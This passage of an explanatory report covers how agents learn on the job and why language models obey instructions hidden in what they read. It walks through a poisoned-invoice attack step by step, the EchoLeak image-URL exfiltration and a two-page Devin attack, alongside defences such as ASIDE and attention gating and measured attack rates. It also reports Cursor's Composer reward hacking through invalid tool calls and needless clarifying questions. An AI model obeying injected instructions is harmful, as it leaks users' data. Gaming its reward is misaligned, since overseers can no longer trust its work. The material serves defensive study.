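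In Tandon and colleagues' tests, the model started every text from the same weights, W₀, so nothing it learned from one text carried over to the next. A company could save the changed weights each night instead, but the tests do not show how well the model would perform after a year of this.

*Titans* (2025), from Google researchers, puts the changing weights in a separate memory network alongside a transformer that handles recent text. The memory changes most when the text is surprising, meaning that the text produces a large gradient. The architecture worked with contexts of more than 2 million tokens, but the largest model had only 760 million parameters. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the system, reports that the results were difficult to reproduce because the researchers released no code and did not specify several design choices.

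*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to a whole network. Some parts update often and pick up new information quickly, while others update rarely and preserve what the network already knows. In one test, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in their context. An ordinary model lost much of the first language after learning the second, while a version whose memory updated at three speeds kept nearly all of it.

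Bing Liu, who wrote the textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea behind the Hope model "was already around" and that the new design probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the training data and design rules for which part should update when. When several parts learn at once, it is also hard to find the one that caused an error. The roboticist Chris Paxton pointed to Hope's size, which was 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that the work was enough for continual learning.

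Liu's criticism seems fair, because the benchmarks tested whether Hope retained information, not whether it could learn a new skill while in use. *Nested Learning* treats forgetting as a natural result of compressing experience into a network of limited size. None of these three designs has public results near the scale of the models in commercial agents.

### Context, weights or both

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of changing an agent's weights with keeping notes. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 109 tasks in four settings. It had to fix 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, do 21 file-management tasks in simulated everyday apps, make 22 measurements in a text-based science laboratory, and repair 44 faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in the same setting share many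 features, such as the layout of the database, so what the agent learns from early tasks can help with later ones.

The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. Afterwards it could add records of the attempts to its context, train an adapter on them, or do both. It then made at least 16 more attempts at the same task to gain experience before moving on. The records were complete, not summarised, and could fill up to about 76,000 tokens. Of the four rules the team tried for choosing records, the best kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space ran out.

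| How the agent adapted | Software bugs (%) | Apps (%) | Laboratory (%) | Database (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Records in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Records and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Records and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

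Keeping records raised the average by 20.6 points, while GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Adding GRPO to the records raised it by another 2.2 points, but that gain is uncertain because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points and results on the apps got worse. Each setting had five random task orders. Under three of the four rules for keeping records, GRPO helped in only 13 or 14 of the 20 resulting sequences. Under the fourth rule, which also kept failed attempts, GRPO raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in every sequence, so the evidence there is stronger.

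The agent's behaviour suggests that changing its weights may have led it to check more. With records in its context, the agent looked up less code and documentation because it already had what it needed, but it also skipped checks that each new task required. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, the agent still looked up little but went back to running queries. It also reran tests more often after editing code and inspected the result more often before finishing a task in the apps.

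In one of the app tasks, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between its user and three roommates. In one attempt with records alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished. In one attempt with GRPO added, it worked out the correct share of $29.75, read back its three requests and finished. All 16 attempts succeeded with GRPO, compared with 10 using records alone and none with SDPO.

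GRPO rewards whole attempts, so when careful attempts succeed more often, training also makes checking more likely. SDPO's teacher already has a solution or an error message in its context, so it has less need to look anything up. Mirtaheri and colleagues suspect that the student learns from the teacher to look things up less, but they haven't tested this explanation. They also haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores. In the last database task of one sequence, the agent trained with GRPO alone ran queries in all 16 attempts and still failed every time, because the grader required the rows to be in an order that the task hadn't specified.

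The team also retested some of the agents that had both records and a trained adapter, removing one or the other, on tasks they had practised. One agent fixed 43.8% of the software bugs with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the records, so the weights had stored something useful beyond what the records provided. But on the apps, the adapter without the records did worse than the original model.

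These results may not carry over directly to an office. The agent had at least 32 tries at each task, all graded automatically, while the assistant can send a client an email only once. The sequences were also short. In the longest one, the 44 database tasks, GRPO alone outscored the best rule for keeping records by 0.4 points. That could mean that training catches up as experience accumulates, though the difference is small. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a study by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat learning in context on a task where the agent had to follow adversarial instructions.

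### Different kinds of change

The best method may depend on what the agent has to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, most of them on Qwen3-8B. Two change only text. GEPA has a model criticise failed attempts and propose edits to the prompt, then keeps the edits that score best, and ACE maintains a playbook. Four, including GRPO and ordinary supervised training, change all the weights. The last two compress text into a small trained component or into temporary weight changes.

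When the model learned tool use, finance and biology in turn, GEPA produced the fastest gains but also the most forgetting. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT, a form of self-distillation, was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting values.

Updating facts gave nearly the opposite result. The model had to learn 500 changes to Wikipedia at each of three stages while keeping facts that had not changed. Harrington and colleagues measured answers with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 at the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes, gaining 6.2 points at its best stage, without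 a matching loss elsewhere.

In a third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise in the next 30 days. The reports give only weak evidence of this. With GRPO, the model got worse on both past and future years, because a share can rise for reasons unrelated to the report, and the training program then rewards the wrong reasoning. With SDFT, its accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%.

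The last test, in a copy of Gmail, was closest to an agent's work. Each task was a chain of steps in which later steps depended on earlier ones, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, a playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful work raised its rate from zero to 40.0%. On ten-step chains, the trained model succeeded 6.7% of the time.

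Harrington and colleagues conclude that text alone is not enough for most kinds of change, which seems to contradict Mirtaheri and colleagues. But the two teams used text differently. Harrington's team tested GEPA and ACE, which repeatedly rewrite a prompt or playbook, and notes tend to decay when a model keeps rewriting them. Mirtaheri's agent kept whole records of its successes. It also had only a few dozen tasks to learn from, few enough for records to cover many of them, while each stage of the Wikipedia test had 500 new facts.

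The results also depend on how the weight-based methods are designed. In Harrington and colleagues' version of SDFT, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, so training pulls new answers towards old ones. This helps when the old answers are still right but hurts when they are not. Their version of SDPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of from feedback in a teacher's context, so we can infer little from its scores about the method described above.

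An office changes in several of these ways at once. The client's new address is a changed fact, the approach of the tax year is a slow trend, and a move into exports is a new subject. A single update rule would probably handle at least one of the three badly.

### Training the prompt and the weights together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026) introduces Fast-Slow Training, which splits learning between a model's prompts and its weights. The method treats prompts as "fast weights", which can change immediately, and the model's own weights as slow ones. In each cycle, the prompt optimizer GEPA first improves a set of four or eight prompts. The model then goes through six steps of reinforcement learning, with the attempts at each problem split equally among the prompts. GEPA then starts again with the updated model.

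A prompt can hold task-specific information, so training has to store less in the weights. The method matched reinforcement learning's best accuracy in a third as many training steps on predicting code output and verifying facts, and in about 70% as many on mathematics. These step counts exclude the computation used to search for better prompts in every cycle. At equal accuracy, the model's answers had moved up to 70% less from the original model's than with reinforcement learning, measured by KL divergence.

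The difference was larger when the task changed. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on fact verification, code and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. During the code stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training ended at 39.8%. In another test, a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone then failed almost completely to learn fact verification. A model trained on mathematics with Fast-Slow Training learned it nearly as well as a copy that had not been trained on mathematics.

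The share of the gain that came from the weights varied by task. On fact verification, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the improved prompts with the original weights scored 10.6%, and the two together scored 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues' explanation for the mathematics result is that this particular model was bad at following instructions. The result also fits the intuition that written advice can explain how to search for evidence but cannot make someone good at algebra.

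Their tasks came from prepared datasets and were mostly graded automatically. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies a similar division during use, for agents that work on a user's computer. After several failures, a model writes new instructions, such as checking that a file exists before trying to read it. These take effect at once. Training an adapter takes longer and briefly interrupts the service, so MetaClaw waits until the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard for 30 minutes.

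Combining notes with weight training creates a problem with old data. Suppose the assistant leaves out a purchase order number on Monday and writes a note about it on Tuesday. If Wednesday's training still includes Monday's failure, it adjusts the weights to correct a mistake the note has already fixed. MetaClaw therefore labels each record with the version of the instructions in use at the time, and discards the older records whenever the instructions change. This keeps the training data relevant but throws away experience that is already scarce.

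On a benchmark of simulated workdays, the full system raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, from 21.4% to 40.6%. Written instructions alone improved no model's accuracy by more than about 32% in relative terms, which would have taken Kimi-K2.5 to roughly 28%. Most of its improvement therefore seems to have come from training the weights, unlike in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the text was short instructions rather than complete records. A separate model also scored the agent's work for training, so the system did not need users to grade it.

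### A new checkpoint every five hours

At least one company trains an agent's weights on live work at scale. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases a new checkpoint of its own model, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026).

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current checkpoint and turns their reactions into rewards. Keeping the agent's edit counts in its favour, and an annoyed reply counts against it. The training program then updates all of the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Because the cycle is short, nearly all of the training data comes from the version being trained, which makes reinforcement learning more stable. The rewards are still noisy, so each update needs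 a very large batch of data.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often with the improved version, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3%. The changes are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. But unlike the benchmarks, the comparison used real customers doing real work.

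The live training also produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers want. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Another case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer could not be penalized for code it did not write. It started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of replies containing an edit would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

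Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide in live training, because real users notice when the work doesn't get done. This is only partly convincing. Cursor found the excess questions through its own monitoring, and a user might well mistake a few extra questions for diligence. An office assistant rewarded for invoices that nobody disputes could learn not to send the ones likely to be disputed, and the company might not find out until the end of the quarter.

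Cursor also trains one Composer model for everyone, so an update can store what most programmers like but not the conventions of one team, which are what the company wants its assistant to learn. Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations. Its users usually reacted to an edit within an hour, an advantage most offices lack, but it expected feedback to become rarer as agents took on longer tasks.

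### What separate weights would cost

The largest laboratories had not publicly followed Cursor by early December 2026. S&P Global (2026) observed in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights during use, and since then no leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose agent that updates its weights for each user. OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse seem to keep what they learn as text. Transformer notes that corporate customers can already train LoRA adapters for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform, but this produces a fixed new version, not an agent that learns as it works.

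Storage is not the main obstacle. A model with 60 layers, each containing seven 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrices, has about 7 billion weights. An adapter with an inner dimension of 16 on every matrix adds 55 million weights, or 110 MB at two bytes each. Adapters for a million customers would take up 110 TB, which costs about $2,750 a month at the monthly price of $25 per terabyte that Cho and colleagues give. A full copy of the model for each customer would cost about $350,000 a month in total. For a model with a trillion weights, each full copy would take up 2 TB and cost $50 a month to store.

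Running a separate full copy of the model for each customer costs far more than storing it, because each copy needs its own processors, which sit idle when that customer is not working. Adapters avoid most of this cost because all customers share the frozen model, and only a small set of added weights differs between them.

An adapter can be cheaper to run than a long context because it can take up less fast memory. At 0.25 MB per token, the 76,000 tokens of records in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment would take about 19 GB in a 60-layer model of the kind described earlier, compared with 0.11 GB for the adapter. The best results came from using both, so a company that wanted those results would have to pay for both.

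Most of the cost comes from producing the updates. For every task, Mirtaheri's GRPO agent made 32 attempts and went through eight training steps. At that rate, an assistant with 40 tasks a day would make 1,280 attempts instead of 40. It couldn't practise on real clients, so somebody would first have to build a simulated office. The company would also need to test the new weights each morning before using them. Cursor spreads the cost of testing a checkpoint over all its users, but a company with its own weights would have to pay the full cost itself.

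## Why do language models obey instructions hidden in what they read?

The office assistant learns from text it has read, whether it keeps notes or trains its weights every night, and anyone who knows its address can add to that text by sending an email. But a stranger's email can take control even before the assistant has learned anything from what it reads, because of how the scaffold passes text to the model and how the model learned to tell one source from another.

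### One sequence of tokens

The scaffold joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the bookkeeper's request, the model's own earlier output and the morning's emails into one sequence. Special tokens mark the role of each part as system, user, assistant or tool. Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat text from a tool as information, never as commands.

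But the markers are only tokens. The model looks them up in the same table as the word "invoice" and processes them with the same weights. In each attention head, the unit that lets a transformer look back at earlier text, the current token gives earlier token j the weight

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Here sⱼ is a score for how well token j's key matches a list of numbers the head computes from the current token. The formula has no term for who wrote token j, so a sentence from a stranger's email gets more attention than the company's rules if its keys match better. Training on examples can make this rare, but it gives no guarantee for wordings the examples did not cover. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore describes role labels and written warnings as useful practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

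In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models keep track of the role markers. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations at each token. Because the wording was identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to real conversations where the wording suggested one role and the markers another. Across four open models, the classifier still rated text that read like a user's message as 76 to 88% user text when the markers labelled it as tool output.

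So inside these models, text that sounds like the user has nearly the same effect as text carrying the user's marker. This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attacker's command stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The surrounding text might also have affected success in some other way, but the link held even among attempts where the text claimed the same role. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may distinguish roles better.

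### One poisoned email

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant on Tuesday for a list of unpaid invoices. An attacker has sent the company an email that looks like an invoice. In a paragraph below the amount, the attacker tells AI systems that forwarding the latest contracts to an outside address is a routine part of handling the invoice.

1. The model requests a search of the inbox. The scaffold finds six emails, including the attacker's, and appends them to the context as tool output.
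2. The model computes the probabilities for the next token. Most of the probability goes to starting the list, but some goes to opening another tool call.
3. If the scaffold picks the token that opens a tool call, that token joins the context and makes a search for contracts more likely. Each further token of the request makes the rest of it more likely in turn.
4. The scaffold checks that the request has the right format and that the assistant has permission to search the files. It then runs the search and appends the contracts to the context.
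5. The model requests an email to the outside address with the contracts attached. The assistant sends emails all day, so the scaffold sends this one too.
6. The model writes the list of unpaid invoices, and the bookkeeper receives a correct answer.

Nothing in the answer would make the bookkeeper suspicious. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) calls such an attack task-preserving. It also sorts prompt injections by whether the user can see the injected text and whether the attacker splits it across several sources. In a documented attack on the coding agent Devin, one web page got the agent to start a web server that exposed its files, and a second page got it to open that server to the internet. A filter that examined each page separately could have missed the danger.

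An attack can work without an extra tool call. For example, a line in a $500 invoice could get the assistant to report a total of $50 while making only the calls the bookkeeper expected.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. Riley Goodside had just published examples in which he told OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an order to output a mocking sentence instead. GPT-3 followed that order, even when Goodside's instructions warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison pointed out that companies were already building products the same way, by joining their own instructions to text from users.

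At first, attackers typed the text directly into the product. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its system rules. An attacker could now leave text where the chatbot would read it, without needing access to the chatbot itself. The poisoned invoice is an attack of this kind.

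Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaks as well. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, objects that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection, because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its maker. The two attacks also require different judgements from the model. Someone attempting a jailbreak usually wants something the developer forbids to everyone, such as malware, so a model could in principle refuse based only on what is requested. A prompt injection may ask for ordinary office work, such as forwarding a contract, which is wrong only because the request comes from a stranger, so the model has to identify who wrote the request.

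Still, both attacks exploit learned behaviour that holds on most inputs but not all. Training makes a model very likely to refuse requests for malware and to ignore commands in tool output when the input resembles the training examples. An attacker can keep rewording the input until it no longer resembles them. Ye and colleagues found that role confusion also causes some jailbreaks, in which the model treated the user's text as its own reasoning. When they reworded this text to keep the argument but remove the style of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

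Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks rather than where the text came from. This would explain why a model can do well on a published test and then fail when people devise new attacks. It would also make some mistakes hard to avoid, because a model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse its own user.

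### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to most databases. A website might look up customers by inserting whatever name a visitor types into a ready-made command. A visitor could then type punctuation that ends the command early, followed by a second command that deletes the customer table, and the database may run both.

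Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so the visitor's text can never become a command.

Willison hoped that language models would one day accept instructions and data separately, as SQL databases can. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought this separation was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the existing design of language models.

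In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned security professionals that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection was dangerous. David C, its technical director for platforms research, made the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application, the model has no separate channel that marks the recruiter's words as the ones to follow.

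Developers who expect a fix like the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection, may buy a product that claims to stop prompt injection and assume they are safe. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage, and that some systems will be too risky to build. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, long after they were first described, because many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Prompt injection could follow the same pattern as companies add language models to most of their software.

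This seems right about today's models, but it doesn't follow that no language model could separate instructions from data. A computer's memory also stores programs and data as the same kind of bits, and engineers had to add mechanisms to keep them apart. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) draws this parallel and proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in a shared space with no enforced separation. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks would succeed, and it doesn't cover models that enforce a separation.

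### Marking data inside the model

Researchers have tried to build that separation into the model. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token. The word "forward" normally has the same embedding in the bookkeeper's request and in the attacker's email, so the model has to work out from the surrounding text which of the two it came from.

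*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token a second embedding, used when the token appears in data. It splits the original embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The two embeddings are perpendicular, because each pair contributes a × (−b) + b × a = 0 to their dot product. The scaffold tracks which text came from an email and applies the rotation to every token in it. An attacker can't undo this by imitating role markers, since the imitation gets rotated too.

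The model then needs training to use the difference. Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. They compared ASIDE with standard models that had the same training and used markers and written explanations to separate the two parts. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher.

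ASIDE also reduced the average success rate of indirect injections, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. To test whether the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave the injected text its ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then obeyed the injections nearly twice as often. But these tests used only single requests and attacks that had not been adapted to the defence, and ASIDE did much worse in an agent. When Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, applied it to a 20-billion-parameter model, the model mostly failed to produce usable tool calls and completed only 10% of the tasks in a standard test of agents.

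Their own method changes attention instead of the embeddings. It labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of a marker, and adds a factor g between 0 and 1 to the attention formula:

aⱼ = gⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ gᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Suppose a head would divide its attention equally between the bookkeeper's request and the attacker's paragraph. If g is 1 for the request and 0.1 for the paragraph, the request gets 1/1.1, or 91%, and the paragraph gets 9%. Each head learns its own factors. Heads that help the model follow instructions can give the email little attention, while others still attend to it so the assistant can summarise it. For a model with 70 billion weights, training adds only 46,080 of these factors and leaves the existing weights unchanged.

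Shilov and colleagues tested this against another language model they had trained to write successful injections. The strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended 20-billion-parameter model and 10% of the time with the new factors. The defended model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed close to the original's. Attackers with access to the model's weights could still succeed, but needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate.

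This is much better than a convention learned from examples, but it isn't equivalent to a parameterised query. Some attention heads have to read the email for the assistant to do its job, and what they read affects everything the model writes next. The method also labels the model's own output as trusted, so if the assistant repeats a line from the attacker's email, the copy counts as trusted text.

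### When the agent has to act on what it reads

Even perfect separation would not be enough, because agents sometimes need to act on what a document says. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked to summarise the document should treat the sentence as text to summarise, but an agent asked to do whatever the document says should obey it. So nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether obeying it would be a mistake.

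Such tasks are common. Programmers tell coding agents to set up software by following its instruction file. The bookkeeper might tell the assistant to book a courier if the client's email says the goods are ready. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 defences and found that 34 could not support tasks in which the user lets something the agent reads determine its next step. A rule against following any instructions found in data would make the agent safer, but partly because it could no longer do these tasks.

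Separating instructions from data also doesn't help when the attacker's text contains no instruction. If a bookkeeper tells the assistant to pay an invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice. A forger who changes the number gets the money even though the assistant treated the whole document as data, and the same fraud works on people.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) turns this into a general argument. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real or an attacker may have made it up, but the agent sees the same thing either way. Let p be the probability that it pays. It then pays a forged request with probability p and refuses a genuine one with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so an agent that falls for only 5% of these forgeries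 must refuse 95% of the genuine requests.

The argument is sound, but it applies only where the agent cannot tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and say that their theorem doesn't establish how often such cases occur. The agent could ask the head of department, check a record of approvals or require a digital signature, and each check would remove some of the ambiguity. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to find claims that no available check covers. Human employees face the same problem, and mostly cope because they know when to ask someone.

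In one of their experiments, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly revised emails to make an assistant running on the same model send a message its user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Most often it invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email thread, and the assistant treated the quotation as the user's permission. The scaffold could distinguish the quotation from a real request, because the quotation arrived in an email and the user's requests came by another route. The assistant failed to use that information, so better separation of user instructions from email content might have helped.

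Training a model to ignore instructions in data can also backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained for this purpose, on emails that falsely claimed the assistant had permission to reply. The user had asked only for a summary, so the model should not have replied to any of them. The original Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails and SecAlign to 88.2%. In a separate test, both models were told to report suspicious content, and SecAlign flagged 54.6% of injections, compared with 89.8% for the original. This is one model with one kind of training, but it shows that a model can resist familiar injections and yet be worse at judging what the user wants.

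A persistent agent has an advantage here because it can learn what its user normally delegates. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents permission for one kind of work, then had the same sender ask for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no history with the sender, and 7.0% after handling up to ten legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. The same history could also help an attacker who managed to shape it early on.

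### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the most dangerous combination of abilities in an agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can control, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read the attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, although an injected instruction could still delete a file or falsify a total.

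The route by which stolen data leaves a system is often the hardest part of an attack to see. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files, and named it EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attacker sent an employee an email that looked like normal business but contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

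Copilot could not send email on its own, so a list of its tools would not have revealed this way of leaking data. Microsoft had installed a filter for injected instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites for images, but the attack got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and reported no known use of it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

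Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system, though it was a demonstration by researchers. Willison lists similar flaws in commercial products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, going back to April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave rather than by making the model better at telling instructions from data. Companies can block these routes in products they control, but not for a user who connects an email account, a folder of files and a web browser from three different suppliers.

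The office assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. It needs the client files to write invoices, it reads emails from strangers because some of them may be new clients, and it has to send the invoices outside the company.

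## How often do attacks on current agents succeed?

Because the office assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, its safety depends heavily on how often it follows instructions in a stranger's email. The newest models rarely do, but published rates vary widely even for one model. A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives three results for the model that runs its dots. GPT-6 Astra followed 0.21% of injected instructions in one test. In a second, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios. In a third, dots received 16,600 malicious emails and followed none of the instructions in them.

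### Why published figures differ

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios. Suppose attackers send ten different emails in each of 100 scenarios, such as stealing a contract or diverting a payment. If exactly one email works in each of 30 scenarios and none work in the other 70, the success rate is 3% per attempt and 30% per scenario. A developer who wants its agent to look secure would presumably report the per-attempt rate because it is lower.

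The success rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts. A fixed test replays attacks written in advance. It takes few resources to run and uses the same attacks on every model, but the developer may have trained its newest model on very similar ones. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the agent responds. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on the model's connections to outside services. The card also gave the share of attacks that failed, while Anthropic gives the share that succeeded.

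The setting can matter even more. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk of letting the model operate a desktop computer.

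Safeguards made a much bigger difference in Anthropic's browser tests. Without them, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the later Claude Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, so the success rate quoted for the same model could differ about sixtyfold depending on whether safeguards were on. To find out what causes a difference between two results, researchers have to vary one condition and keep the others fixed. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws this approach from a study of 14 models.

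### From one attempt to a thousand

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the office assistant receives four hostile emails a day, it will read 1,000 of them in 250 working days. If it has a 0.1% chance of obeying each one, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 0.1% for an assistant that shuts down after reading one. Reducing the chance per email tenfold, to 0.01%, lowers the risk over the year to about 9.5%.

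Real attempts are not independent. In 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% after 100, which is far too high.

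One explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 37% of scenarios are impossible to break and that each attempt on the remaining 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate is still 4.7% for a single attempt, but it rises to only 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, very close to what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios could fit these three rates just as well. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula overestimates how many of them an attacker will break over repeated attempts.

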